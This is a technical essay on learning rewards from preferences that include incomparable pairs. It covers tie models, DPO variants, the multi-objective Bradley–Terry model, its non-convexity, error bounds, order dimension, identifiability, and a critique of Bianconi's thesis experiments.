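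Christiano and colleagues split the vote only for clips of equal merit. Doing so for an incomparable pair would create an exchange rate that the labeller never gave. Splitting the vote on trips A and B pushes 4w − 2 towards zero, and so pushes w towards 0.5. Trips B and C are also incomparable, and splitting the vote on them pushes w towards 0.67. Fitting both pairs together gives a w of about 0.56. This value depends on the positions of the three trips, so a different set of incomparable trips would give a different value.

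### Throwing the pair away

When labellers judged two clips incomparable, Christiano and colleagues dropped the pair, and Bianconi notes that a 2018 follow-up on Atari games did the same. Developers of language models also drop pairs without a clear winner. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar answers, and the Qwen2 team kept only the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

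Dropping the pair avoids giving the learner a false preference. But if the labeller judges by dominance, the remaining pairs provide very little information about how to trade one objective for another. The preference for A over C shows only that the weight on speed is positive. The fitted reward will still contain some exchange rate, so it matters where that rate comes from.

An experiment by Bianconi gives one answer. An agent moves around a grid of five by five cells, starting in the bottom-left corner. The goal is in the bottom-right corner, and obstacles block the middle cells of the top and bottom rows. There are three objectives, each with its own reward per step:

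- **Goal:** 1 in the goal cell and −0.1 everywhere else.
- **Row:** 0 in the top row and half a point less for each row further down, reaching −2 at the bottom.
- **Obstacles:** −1 in any cell that touches an obstacle, even diagonally, and 0 elsewhere.

Bianconi generated 300 trajectories by moving at random and had a simulated labeller compare all 44,850 pairs. The labeller drew its answers from one of two four-label formulas. Bianconi then fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the answers, counting each equal pair as half a win for each trajectory and dropping the incomparable pairs.

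The result was a single reward map that looked like an average of the separate ones, both with all three objectives and with only the goal and the obstacles. Ten fits from different starting points reached almost exactly the same loss, so a failed search does not explain the resemblance. Bianconi judged the resemblance by eye and did not train an agent on the learned reward.

The average follows from the simulated labeller's formulas. In both, the odds of preferring the first trajectory to the second depend only on the sum of the utility differences, which weights every objective equally. Once the incomparable pairs are removed, the strict preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model of that sum. The experiment shows that discarding incomparable pairs merges the objectives into one score, but the equal weights come from the simulation, and labels from real people could produce different ones.

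An average can also be a poor guide to behaviour. With all three rewards, a step in the goal cell is worth 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 in total, while a step in the top-left corner is worth −0.1 + 0 + 0 = −0.1. An agent that maximised the exact average would climb from its starting cell to the top-left corner and stay there instead of heading for the goal. If the row penalties were a fifth as large, the goal cell would be worth 0.6, more than any other cell on the grid. This change of units doesn't affect which trajectories dominate which, but it means that an agent maximising the average should go to the goal instead of the corner.

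The Bradley–Terry model's losses can't be fairly compared with those of the four-label models. With three objectives, the Bradley–Terry loss was about 2,730 under one labeller formula and 3,523 under the other, while the matching four-label models had losses of about 5,203 and 13,278. These losses are sums over pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model left out every incomparable pair, so its sums have fewer terms. Predicting one of four labels is also harder than predicting one of two. A fairer test would check how often each model picks the right winner in new pairs with a clear preference.

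### Calling it a tie

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley–Terry model decades ago. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes the two best-known versions. Both give each option a positive strength λ, equal to e raised to the power of its utility.

In the version by Rao and Kupper (1967), the probabilities are

P(A ≻ B) = λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B)

P(B ≻ A) = λ_B / (λ_B + θλ_A)

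P(A ≈ B) = (θ² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + θλ_B)(λ_B + θλ_A)]

where θ is greater than 1. The formula describes a judge who estimates the difference in utility with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than ln θ in either direction. A larger θ means a less perceptive judge and more ties.

Davidson (1970) instead sets the three probabilities in the ratio

P(A ≻ B) : P(B ≻ A) : P(A ≈ B) = λ_A : λ_B : ν√(λ_Aλ_B)

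where ν controls how common ties are. This keeps the odds of A beating B at λ_A to λ_B, as in the original Bradley–Terry model, which Rao and Kupper's version does not. The chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning.

The table shows the chance of a tie when θ is 3 and ν is 2. With these values, two equally good options tie half the time.

| Difference in utility | Tie, Rao and Kupper | Tie, Davidson |
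|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

In both models, ties are most likely when the options have the same utility, and become less likely as the difference in utility grows. This makes sense for a labeller who can't see much difference between two trips. Our labeller sees a large difference between A and B, so recording their answer as a tie leads to false predictions.

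With equal weights, A and B have the same total, so the model gives them a 50% chance of a tie. It gives the same chance to the pair made up of a reckless 15-minute trip with vector (5, 0) and a very careful 35-minute trip with vector (1, 4). A person would surely decline to rank that pair more often than A and B, but the size of the conflict has no effect on the predicted chance of a tie. Raising θ or ν to match a labeller who often answers "incomparable" doesn't solve this, because it also makes ties more likely for pairs with a clear winner.

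If A gained four points of speed, its chance of a tie with B would be 5% under Rao and Kupper's formula, but a labeller who judges by dominance would still decline to rank the two.

A threshold can account for the labels on A, B and C if B's utility is halfway between the other two, but it fails when we add a fourth trip. Trip D takes 15 minutes with the same hard braking as A, so its vector is (5, 1). The labeller prefers D to A and A to C, and can't rank B against any of them. On a single scale, D must be more than one threshold above A, and A more than one threshold above C. D and C are then more than two thresholds apart, so B can't be within one threshold of both, and no choice of utilities reproduces all the labels.

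Model C, one of three models in Bianconi's thesis, is in effect Rao and Kupper's tie model with "incomparable" in place of "tie". It has a separate set of weights for each objective, but its predictions depend only on the sum of the utilities. The labels therefore don't determine how to divide the sum between the objectives, and Bianconi found that the sets of weights tended to become identical.

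Bianconi also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to compare the models' label probabilities with those of the simulated labellers. When the two four-label formulas generated the labels, Model C scored 0.079 and 0.135, while models built on those formulas scored between 0.004 and 0.008. Part of the gap may arise because Model C has only three labels, none of them for equal pairs.

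These objections don't apply to tie models for options that really are equal. The four-label model by Drago and colleagues becomes Davidson's model when there is only one objective and incomparability is ruled out.

### Ties in language-model training

Ties have recently returned to the training of language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The reward margin measures how much more this training has raised the probability of one answer than of the other. DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to increase it for every preferred answer.

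Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry with Rao and Kupper's formula in one variant and Davidson's in another. Both variants still increase the margin between the two options when one wins, but they push it towards zero when the options tie.

In the translation tests, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores counted as a tie. For summaries, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO and counted the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie.

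Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. With ties added, the two variants still performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they stayed closer to the original model. The 2025 version of the paper by Chen and colleagues also reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model in a similar way to handle frequent ties and inconsistent labels.

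Discarding ties also led DPO models to strongly prefer one translation over another of nearly equal quality. In one setting, their margins on new tied pairs averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for the Rao and Kupper variant. The variant correctly identified 72% of tied pairs, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO, but its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 75% rather than 87%. Training only on pairs with a winner seems to make a model favor one option even when neither is clearly better, and the same could happen when developers discard incomparable pairs.

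Every tie in the experiments was a pair with similar scores on a single scale, so these results don't show that a tie is a good label for a conflict. The method treats two translations with similar scores alike, whether they are almost the same or one is accurate but clumsy and the other fluent but loose.

In this setting, the mistake might do limited damage. Chen and colleagues show that, in theory, the ideal DPO model keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of two tied answers. Keeping that ratio for the accurate and the fluent translation is a reasonable response to a labeller who won't choose. But the training also teaches the model that the two answers are worth the same, which can affect how it judges other pairs. It leaves no record that the objectives conflicted, so nobody could later offer users a choice between accuracy and fluency.

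### Earlier models that kept incomparability

Incomparability has been part of preference-based reinforcement learning since its early days. Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) required only a partial order over trajectories, so some pairs could have no ranking. In one of their tests, the agent chooses chemotherapy doses over several months for a simulated cancer patient. Higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic. A treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient doesn't. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and the worst toxicity during treatment. A harsh treatment that leaves a small tumour and a mild one that leaves a larger tumour are therefore incomparable.

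This is the same kind of conflict as between trips A and B, and the task needs no exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size. But the method learned to rank the available actions in each situation. It didn't use the unranked pairs to work out hidden objectives, and it produced a single policy, although different policies might suit different patients.

A 2017 survey by Christian Wirth and colleagues listed this gap among the field's future challenges. As Bianconi recounts, the survey noted that no algorithm could produce a set of undominated policies from data with incomparable pairs, and it suggested learning a multidimensional utility and then applying multi-objective reinforcement learning. A 2022 review by Youssef Abdelkareem and colleagues still described the explicit treatment of incomparability as an open problem. Bianconi's thesis starts from the 2017 suggestion and follows it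 closely.

Statisticians had also given options more than one number. Drago and colleagues mention a Bradley–Terry model by David Causeur and François Husson (2005) that gives each option two numbers, for uses like taste tests, where a single ranking makes little sense. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims (2016) used vectors to model players who beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In both models every comparison still has a winner, and an option that is better on every dimension is not necessarily the likely winner.

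Some research on duelling bandits comes closer to the four-label model. In a duelling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Julien Audiffren and Liva Ralaivola (2017) studied a version in which some options are incomparable, so there may be several best ones. Their algorithm finds the whole undominated set without being told which pairs are incomparable. This is difficult because the two options in an incomparable pair win equally often, just as they do in a nearly equal pair. The algorithm distinguishes the two cases using decoys, extra options with a known relation to one of the pair. Trip C serves a similar purpose in Eliaz and Ok's test for indecision. Audiffren and Ralaivola's algorithm doesn't, however, learn how good each option is on each objective.

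Karlson Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020) learned several hidden utilities. In their data, people choose a subset of the options they are shown, and the model gives each option a vector of utilities so that the chosen options are those that no other option in the set dominates. Alessio Benavoli, Dario Azzimonti and Dario Piga (2023) developed a probabilistic model on the same principle, motivated partly by conflicting characteristics. Their method also estimates the number of utilities, which Drago and colleagues assume is known.

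Like Eliaz and Ok's test, these methods need choices from several sets to tell incomparable options from equal ones, whereas a single question is enough with the fourth label.

Bianconi describes learning a multi-dimensional reward from incomparable pairs as an unexplored direction. That seems fair for reinforcement learning, where researchers had called for such a method in the surveys but nobody had developed one. The claim is too strong for preference learning in general, because researchers studying choice sets had already inferred hidden objectives from people's failure to pick a single best option. The newer part is giving incomparability its own label and probability, separate from indifference, and using it to learn rewards for an agent's behaviour.

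## Why are incomparable pairs harder to learn from, and how well does fitting work?

Fitting a comparison model by maximum likelihood means finding the utilities that make the labels most probable. In practice, a program minimises a loss, which is the sum of −ln(p) over all labels, where p is the label's probability under the model. A label with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30.

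The search usually runs downhill. The program starts from some set of weights, changes them in a direction that lowers the loss, and stops when no small change lowers it further. This stopping point is a local minimum, and a better one may lie elsewhere unless the loss is convex. A function f is convex if, for any two points x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

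A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex. If the labeller prefers the first trip, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first trip's utility minus the second's. The loss is 2.13 at x = −2, 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.13 at x = 2. The average of the outer two values is 1.13, which is above 0.69, as convexity requires. When utilities are weighted sums of features, x is linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in the weights too.

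### The loss for an incomparable pair

In the multi-objective Bradley–Terry (MOBT) model by Drago and colleagues, each of the four labels has a score, and a label's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. With two objectives, the scores are (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 for ≻, the negative of that for ≺, a constant α for ≈, and γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β for ∥. The constant γ sets how strongly disagreement between the objectives raises the score for ∥, and β shifts that score by the same amount for every pair.

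Take α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and consider pairs with δ = (x, −x), where one trip gains on speed exactly what it loses on safety. The scores for ≻ and ≺ are then zero, and the loss for the label ∥ is

ln(2 + e + e^(0.71|x|)) − 0.71|x|.

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of ∥ | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Loss for ∥ | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

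The loss is 0.45 at both ends and 1.74 in the middle, so the straight line between the ends runs far below the curve.

The hump arises because ∥ doesn't depend on which trip comes first. Trips A and B have x = 2, or x = −2 in the opposite order. The learner can infer from the label that the objectives disagree about A and B, but not which objective favours A. If the starting weights put x at −1, a downhill search moves towards −3. To reach 2, it would have to pass through zero, where the two trips look identical and the label is least probable.

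This does no harm with one pair, because the names of the two objectives are arbitrary, but it can cause problems with several. Suppose the labeller finds both A and C incomparable with B, and B is worse on speed in both cases. The starting weights might have one objective favouring A over B and the other favouring C over B. To get the same objective to favour both A and C over B, the search may have to make one of the pairs look equal along the way, which raises the loss for that pair.

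### Why a different formula would not help

Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no reasonable four-label model has a loss that is convex in δ for all four labels. Reasonable here means only that the most probable label is a strict preference when one trip is far better on every objective, ≈ when δ is zero, and ∥ when δ is far from zero in a direction where some objectives gain as much as others lose.

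The proof assumes that such a model exists and follows the probabilities along the line (x, −x), or a similar line if there are more objectives. It uses the fact that once a convex function starts to rise, it keeps rising at least as steeply, so it can't level off at a finite value. A convex function that approaches a finite value at both ends of the line must therefore be constant.

1. At both ends of the line, ∥ is the most probable of four labels, so its probability there is more than 1/4 and its loss is finite. Its loss is therefore constant, and ∥ has the same probability p everywhere on the line.
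2. At x = 0, ≈ is more probable than ∥. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so p is less than 1/2.
3. Suppose ≈ kept some probability at one end. Its loss would be finite there, so its probability could not fall on the way from zero to that end. It would still exceed p, but ∥ has to win at the ends. The probability of ≈ must therefore shrink to nothing in both directions.
4. That leaves 1 − p for ≻ and ≺ to share at each end. Both must stay below p, so each has more than 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses are finite at both ends, and their probabilities are constant too.
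5. With three probabilities constant, the fourth is constant as well. Since ≈ shrinks to nothing at the ends, it is zero everywhere, including at x = 0, where it should be the most probable label. This is a contradiction.

Bianconi's thesis has an earlier and much shorter proof that the loss is not convex. It assumes that the probability of ∥ approaches 1 at the ends and 0 in the middle, so the loss goes from zero up to infinity and back, which no convex function can do. But Model A, one of the thesis's two four-label models and a close relative of MOBT, gives ∥ some probability even when δ is zero, so it doesn't strictly meet this assumption. The later proof depends only on which label is most probable at each extreme, so it covers models of this kind.

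In MOBT, only the pairs marked ∥ cause the difficulty, by making the loss non-convex. The loss for any label is a convex term, the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, minus the label's own score. The scores for ≻, ≺ and ≈ are linear or constant, so subtracting them keeps the loss convex, but the score for ∥ is V-shaped, and subtracting it puts a peak in the middle. A dataset with no incomparable pairs therefore has a convex loss. Model C, the thesis's tie model, has a convex loss for every dataset, but only because it does not distinguish conflicts from ties.

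The theorem removes the guarantee that a search will reach the lowest loss. A search may still find a good fit, because a non-convex loss can have only one minimum, or several that are almost equally good. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the fit will be without the guarantee.

### How large can the error be?

Drago and colleagues bound the error for utilities that are weighted sums of k known features. The weights form a d × k table, with one row for each objective. No weight exceeds R in absolute value, and the features of any two trajectories are at most a distance Λ apart. The learner has N independent labels from a labeller who follows the MOBT model.

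They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Here it equals the average extra loss on new pairs from predicting with the fitted model instead of the labeller's own. If the search finds the global minimum, then with probability at least 1 − q,

D ≤ Õ( R Λ d^(3/2) k √(ln(1/q) / N) ),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Leaving those factors aside, four times as many labels halve the bound, and twice as many features double it. If the labeller doesn't follow the MOBT model, the bound grows by the divergence between the labeller and the closest MOBT model, which more data can't reduce.

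A downhill search guarantees only a local minimum. For that case, with γ fixed in advance at a value no smaller than the labeller's own γ*, the bound becomes

D ≤ Õ( γ* R Λ d^(3/2) k √(ln(1/q) / N) + γ* R Λ √(dk) P(∥) ).

P(∥) is the chance that the labeller marks a randomly chosen pair as incomparable. The new term is proportional to P(∥), so it is zero if the labeller never uses ∥. It doesn't contain N, so collecting more labels doesn't change it.

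The extra term can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose there are three objectives and 25 features, γ* is 0.5, the labeller marks 30% of pairs as incomparable, and R and Λ are both 1, the smallest values the theorem allows. With the constant from the proof included, the extra term is about 2.6. By comparison, a model that ignores the trips and gives each label a probability of one quarter has a D of at most ln 4, or 1.39. Real searches may do better than the theorem's worst-case bound, but the guarantee alone can't show that a search will do well on a problem of this size.

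Choosing pairs with less conflict would lower P(∥) and shrink the extra term. But the conflicting pairs are the ones that show how the objectives differ, so a dataset with very few of them would be easy to fit but not very informative.

### An exact method for two objectives

With two objectives, we can find the global minimum with certainty. The loss is non-convex only because of a term |z·xᵢ| for each incomparable pair i, where xᵢ is the difference between the two trajectories' features and z is the difference between the two objectives' weights. The sign of z·xᵢ depends on which objective favours the first trajectory, and the absolute value removes it. If we knew the sign for every pair, we could replace |z·xᵢ| with z·xᵢ or −z·xᵢ, and the loss would be convex.

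Drago and colleagues solve a convex problem for each possible combination of signs and keep the solution with the lowest loss. Wrong signs can only overstate the original loss, so the lowest of these minima is its global minimum.

Suppose the only incomparable pairs are A against B and C against B, and the features are the speed and safety points. The feature differences are (2, −2) and (1, −2), and each pair can take either sign, which gives four combinations. Swapping the names of the objectives turns two of these into the other two, so only two problems need solving: one where the same objective favours both A and C over B, and one where one objective favours A over B and the other favours C over B.

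With m incomparable pairs there are 2^m combinations, but no single z can produce most of them. The number of problems to solve is at most

C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 100 incomparable pairs, this comes to 100 problems with two features, 4,951 with three and about 3.9 million with five. For 1,000 pairs and 25 features, the limit is above 10^48. The method is therefore practical only when a few features describe each trajectory.

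If it can be run, the extra term in the error bound disappears. Drago and colleagues also show that, with two objectives, a local minimum adds error only through incomparable pairs where it misidentifies which objective favours the first trajectory. The larger the conflict in such a pair, the more error the pair can add.

The same trick doesn't work with three objectives, because their disagreement has a direction in a plane rather than just a sign, as it does with two, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Whether an efficient exact method exists for three objectives is an open problem.

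### How many objectives do the labels need?

The bounds and the exact method assume that the number of objectives, d, is known. A designer who has told the labeller to judge speed and safety knows that d is 2. A designer who doesn't know d might look for the smallest value that fits the labels. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) studies this problem for labellers who make no errors and whose judgements are transitive.

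Each objective ranks all the trajectories from best to worst. A set of rankings reproduces the labels if the labeller prefers one trajectory to another exactly when it is higher in every ranking. For the trips A, B and C and the 15-minute trip D, which brakes as hard as A, reproducing the labels takes two rankings, because a single ranking would leave no pair incomparable. One is D, A, C, B and the other is B, D, A, C. D is above A and A is above C in both, but B is last in one and first in the other, so B is incomparable with the other three.

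Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number of rankings the order dimension. The 2025 paper proves that this is also the smallest number of entries utility vectors need to reproduce the labels. Constructing the shortest vectors is NP-hard, because computing the order dimension is. Even deciding whether three rankings are enough is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

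Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much in the worst case. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a number of rankings within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the minimum for n trajectories, for any ε > 0. When n is large and ε is small, such a guarantee would be hardly better than using n rankings.

Drago and colleagues therefore offer a fast method that can use more objectives than necessary. It uses as many rankings as the width of the order, which is the size of the largest group of trajectories that are all incomparable with one another. The width is never smaller than the order dimension, but it can be much larger. For example, if each of ten trips is faster and less safe than the one before, all ten are incomparable and the width is 10. But two rankings would be enough, one by speed and one by safety.

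This matters for a suggestion in Bianconi's thesis to add dimensions to the reward as an estimate of the width grows. For the ten trips, that could lead to eight more objectives than needed. Drago and colleagues mention a more promising approach, which is to fit models with different values of d and compare how well they predict labels not used in the fitting. This approach also works with inconsistent labellers, whose answers may not form a partial order.

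### Recovering known weights

The experiments in Bianconi's thesis give some idea of how fitting works in practice, though all the labellers were simulated. Bianconi knew of no public preference dataset in any field that included incomparable pairs.

The first experiment had two objectives and three features. Bianconi generated 10,000 points with random features between 0 and 1, and a simulated labeller compared 5,000 random pairs of them. The models were trained on 4,000 of these pairs and tested on the other 1,000. Bianconi tested the thesis's two four-label models, A and B, and its tie model, C. In each case the labeller and the learner used the same formula, and the learner was given the model's constants, so it had to fit only the six weights.

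| | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| True weights, as printed | 1, 2, 3 | 4, −1, 5 |
| Model A | 1.4, 2.2, 3.3 | 5.3, −1.0, −6.2 |
| Model B | 3.3, 4.3, 5.9 | 10.8, −1.5, −11.5 |
| Model C | 1.6, 0.3, −1.1 | 2.1, 0.5, −0.4 |

Bianconi describes the weights from Models A and B as very close to the true ones, apart from a scale factor. But the last true weight is printed as 5, while the fitted value is a large negative number in both models, which would be a serious failure if the printed numbers are correct.

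A misprint seems much more likely. If the true weight was −5, the two objectives' weights for each feature add up to 5, 1 and −2. Model B's sums are 14.1, 2.8 and −5.6, each about 2.8 times the corrected sum. Even Model C, which can't separate the objectives, gives 3.8, 0.7 and −1.5, close to three quarters of the corrected sums. With the printed 5, the last sum would be 8, and all three models' results for it would have the wrong sign.

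The models recovered the sums well but the split between the objectives only roughly. After the correction, Model A's individual weights are between 1.0 and 1.35 times their true values, and Model B's are between 1.5 and 3.3 times.

Bianconi then trained each model on labels from labellers that followed each of the three formulas. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) for all nine combinations.

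| Learner | Labeller A | Labeller B | Labeller C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| Model B | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Model C | 0.079 | 0.135 | 0.003 |

The model with the same formula as the labeller fit that labeller best, but Models A and B fit each other's labellers almost as well. This favours Model A and its successor, MOBT, because Model A's calculations grow only in proportion to the number of objectives, while Model B's double with each one added. The test can't show whether either formula resembles how people compare options.

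### Fitting on the grid

The other experiments used the grid from the Bradley–Terry test, again with 44,850 pairs and all three objectives. Bianconi ran the search ten times from different starting weights to see whether it got stuck. The search used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

Model A's final losses ranged from 5,201.8 to 5,204.7 and Model B's from 13,264.6 to 13,345.0, while the losses of the convex Bradley–Terry fits on the same grid varied by less than 0.4. The non-convex searches reached slightly different solutions, but the loss of Model B's worst run was only about 0.002 per pair higher than that of its best. This gap is far smaller than the error bound for local minima would suggest.

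Bianconi suggests that the loss behaves almost like a convex one when only a small share of pairs are incomparable. This may be right, although the rewards on the grid were meant to produce many incomparable pairs. Varying the share of incomparable pairs while keeping everything else the same would test the explanation and show whether the error grows with P(∥) as the bound allows.

For each pair, Bianconi compared the fitted model's most probable label with the labeller's. The F1 score combines precision, the share of a label's predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of its true cases that the model identifies. A perfect model scores 1. Model A scored 0.93 and Model B 0.90. The models were tested on the same pairs they were fitted to, but with only 77 parameters and 44,850 labels they had little room to memorise them. The scores don't show that Model A is better, because each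 model had a different labeller.

The choice of algorithm made a large difference. With Adam, a method common in training neural networks that updates the weights from small batches of data, Model A's F1 score fell to 0.69 and Model B's to 0.76, though fitting was about ten times faster. The thesis calls this a slight worsening, but the drop seems larger than that. Adam may have got stuck in local minima, or its settings may have suited the problem badly. Fitting the convex Bradley–Terry model with Adam would help distinguish these explanations.

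### Fewer labels and noisier labellers

Bianconi also fitted Model B to smaller samples of pairs.

| Labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 44,850 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The F1 score fell slightly between 500 and 1,000 labels and then more than doubled. Bianconi judged the learned rewards to be roughly right from a few thousand labels onwards, which is a lot of labelling for a person to do for a grid with 25 cells. The pairs were random. Choosing informative pairs might reduce the number of labels needed, but Bianconi leaves this for future work.

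Further tests of Model B used two kinds of noisy labeller. The first drew a label from the model's probabilities as before, but with probability ε replaced it with one of the other three labels at random. The second gave the most probable label, except for random errors at rate ε.

| Error rate ε | F1, labels drawn at random | F1, most probable label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
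| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | not tested |

The first column of scores is hard to explain by noise alone. An error rate of 0.001 changes about 45 of the 44,850 labels, which can hardly lower the score from 0.90 to 0.74, and an error rate ten times higher gave a better score. Poor fits in some runs could explain this. Heavy noise clearly lowers the scores, but they are too uneven to show how much a small amount of noise matters.

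The second labeller's answers were easier to predict at every error rate the two labellers shared, but the rewards learned from them looked worse. At an error rate of 0.001, Bianconi found that the model still captured the row penalties well from the first labeller, but the penalties it learned from the second were already very noisy. This is probably because a labeller's inconsistency carries information about the size of utility differences. A Bradley–Terry labeller picks the better trip more reliably when the utility difference is larger, so the learner can tell a small difference from a large one. A labeller who always picks the better trip gives the same answer in both cases, so a model can predict the labels very well and still learn the wrong rewards.

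## What do the labels reveal about the objectives, and which policies can be recovered?

A learner with unlimited labels and a search that always found the best fit could work out exactly how likely the labeller is to give each label to each pair of trips. It might still not know the labeller's objectives, because different objectives can lead to the same label probabilities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a comparison model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its labels is enough to infer a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well even with infinite data, and ask how much this matters for tasks such as training a policy.

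Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a constant to every trip's speed score doesn't change the agent's best choice. Drago and colleagues identify the other ambiguities that remain in the MOBT model, some of which do change what the agent does.

### What the label probabilities depend on

In the MOBT model, the probability of each label depends only on the sum of the entries in the utility difference δ and on their spread, which measures how much the objectives disagree. The spread is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each entry and the average entry. For trips A and B, δ is (2, −2), so the average is zero and the spread is √8, or 2.83. For A and C, δ is (1, 0), so the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.71.

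For any number of objectives, the score for ∥ is γ × spread + β, while the other scores are still half the sum for ≻, minus half the sum for ≺, and α for ≈. The conflict sensitivity, γ, sets how readily disagreement produces the label "incomparable". The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so a learner who knows the probabilities can work backwards:

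1. Comparing ≻ with ≺ gives the sum of the entries in δ.
2. Comparing ≈ with ≺ gives α plus half the sum. The sum is known, so this gives α.
3. Comparing ∥ with ≺ gives γ × spread + β plus half the sum, and so gives γ × spread + β.
4. If a trip appears against an exact repeat of itself, the spread is zero and only β remains. Subtracting β elsewhere gives γ × spread for every pair.

The learner can get no further, because nothing else about δ affects the labels.

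The pairs also need enough variety. With k features, the learner needs at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences, which is 3 for two features and 325 for 25. If the features are the speed and safety points, the three pairs formed by trips A, B and C, plus one repeated trip to reveal β, are enough.

The labels thus fix the sum of the objectives, up to a constant. This sum weights every objective equally, but the units come from the labeller. If someone's strict preferences treat a point of safety like two points of speed, the fitted safety scores will be twice as large. Fitting the model therefore assigns the labeller an exchange rate, estimated from the pairs they rank. The model fits poorly for someone who has no such rate, and the sum may not mean much for them.

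The labels don't reveal how the sum divides between the objectives. They give the product γ × spread, so a small γ with a large spread looks the same as a large γ with a small spread. The spread is also a length, so it doesn't show which objectives favour which trip. With a single objective, the spread is always zero, so neither problem arises.

### Getting the scale of the conflict wrong

Suppose the labeller's γ is 0.25 but the learner assumes 0.5. For a pair with δ = (3, −3), the spread is 4.24 and γ × spread is 1.06. The learner gets the same 1.06 from δ = (1.5, −1.5), which has half the spread. If α is 1 and β is 0, both versions give probabilities of 0.13 for ≻, 0.13 for ≺, 0.36 for ≈ and 0.38 for ∥. Neither collecting more labels nor fitting γ along with the utilities can distinguish the two versions, because γ and the spread affect the labels only through their product.

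Let c be the labeller's γ divided by the assumed γ, so that c = 0.5 in this example. Each trip's learned scores have the same average as its true scores, but their distances from that average are multiplied by c. Trip A's true vector of (4, 1) becomes (3.25, 1.75), and trip B's changes from (2, 3) to (2.25, 2.75). Both trips still total 5, but the gap between them on each objective has halved.

The learned speed score is now 0.75 × speed + 0.25 × safety. If a designer asks the agent to maximise speed alone, the agent will still give safety a quarter of the weight. More generally, a weight of w on learned speed acts like a weight of 0.5 + c(w − 0.5) on true speed. In this example, as w goes from 0 to 1, the true weight goes only from 0.25 to 0.75.

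Policies that are best only at extreme weights therefore cannot be recovered. Suppose trip E takes 19 minutes and has a safety score of 0, so its vector is (4.2, 0). E is faster than A and B, so neither dominates it. But its learned speed score is 3.15, lower than A's 3.25, so an agent told to optimize only for speed would choose A. No weights on the learned scores would select E. Losing E may not matter much, but the most cautious policies are lost in the same way at the other extreme.

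Assuming too small a γ is worse. If the labeller's γ is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.25, c is 2 and the learned speed score is 1.5 × speed − 0.5 × safety. An agent that maximises this score will give up a little speed to make the trip more dangerous. The guarantees by Drago and colleagues therefore require c to be at most 1, meaning that the assumed γ is at least as large as the labeller's.

A designer can sometimes find a safe value to assume for γ. If one trip dominates another, it seems reasonable to expect that the labeller is more likely to prefer it than to call the two incomparable. Drago and colleagues show that, with two objectives and β no higher than zero, the model guarantees this when γ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. Assuming 0.71 would therefore keep c below 1 for any labeller in that range. But for a labeller with a γ of 0.1, c would be only 0.14, and the agent could hardly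 move away from equal weights.

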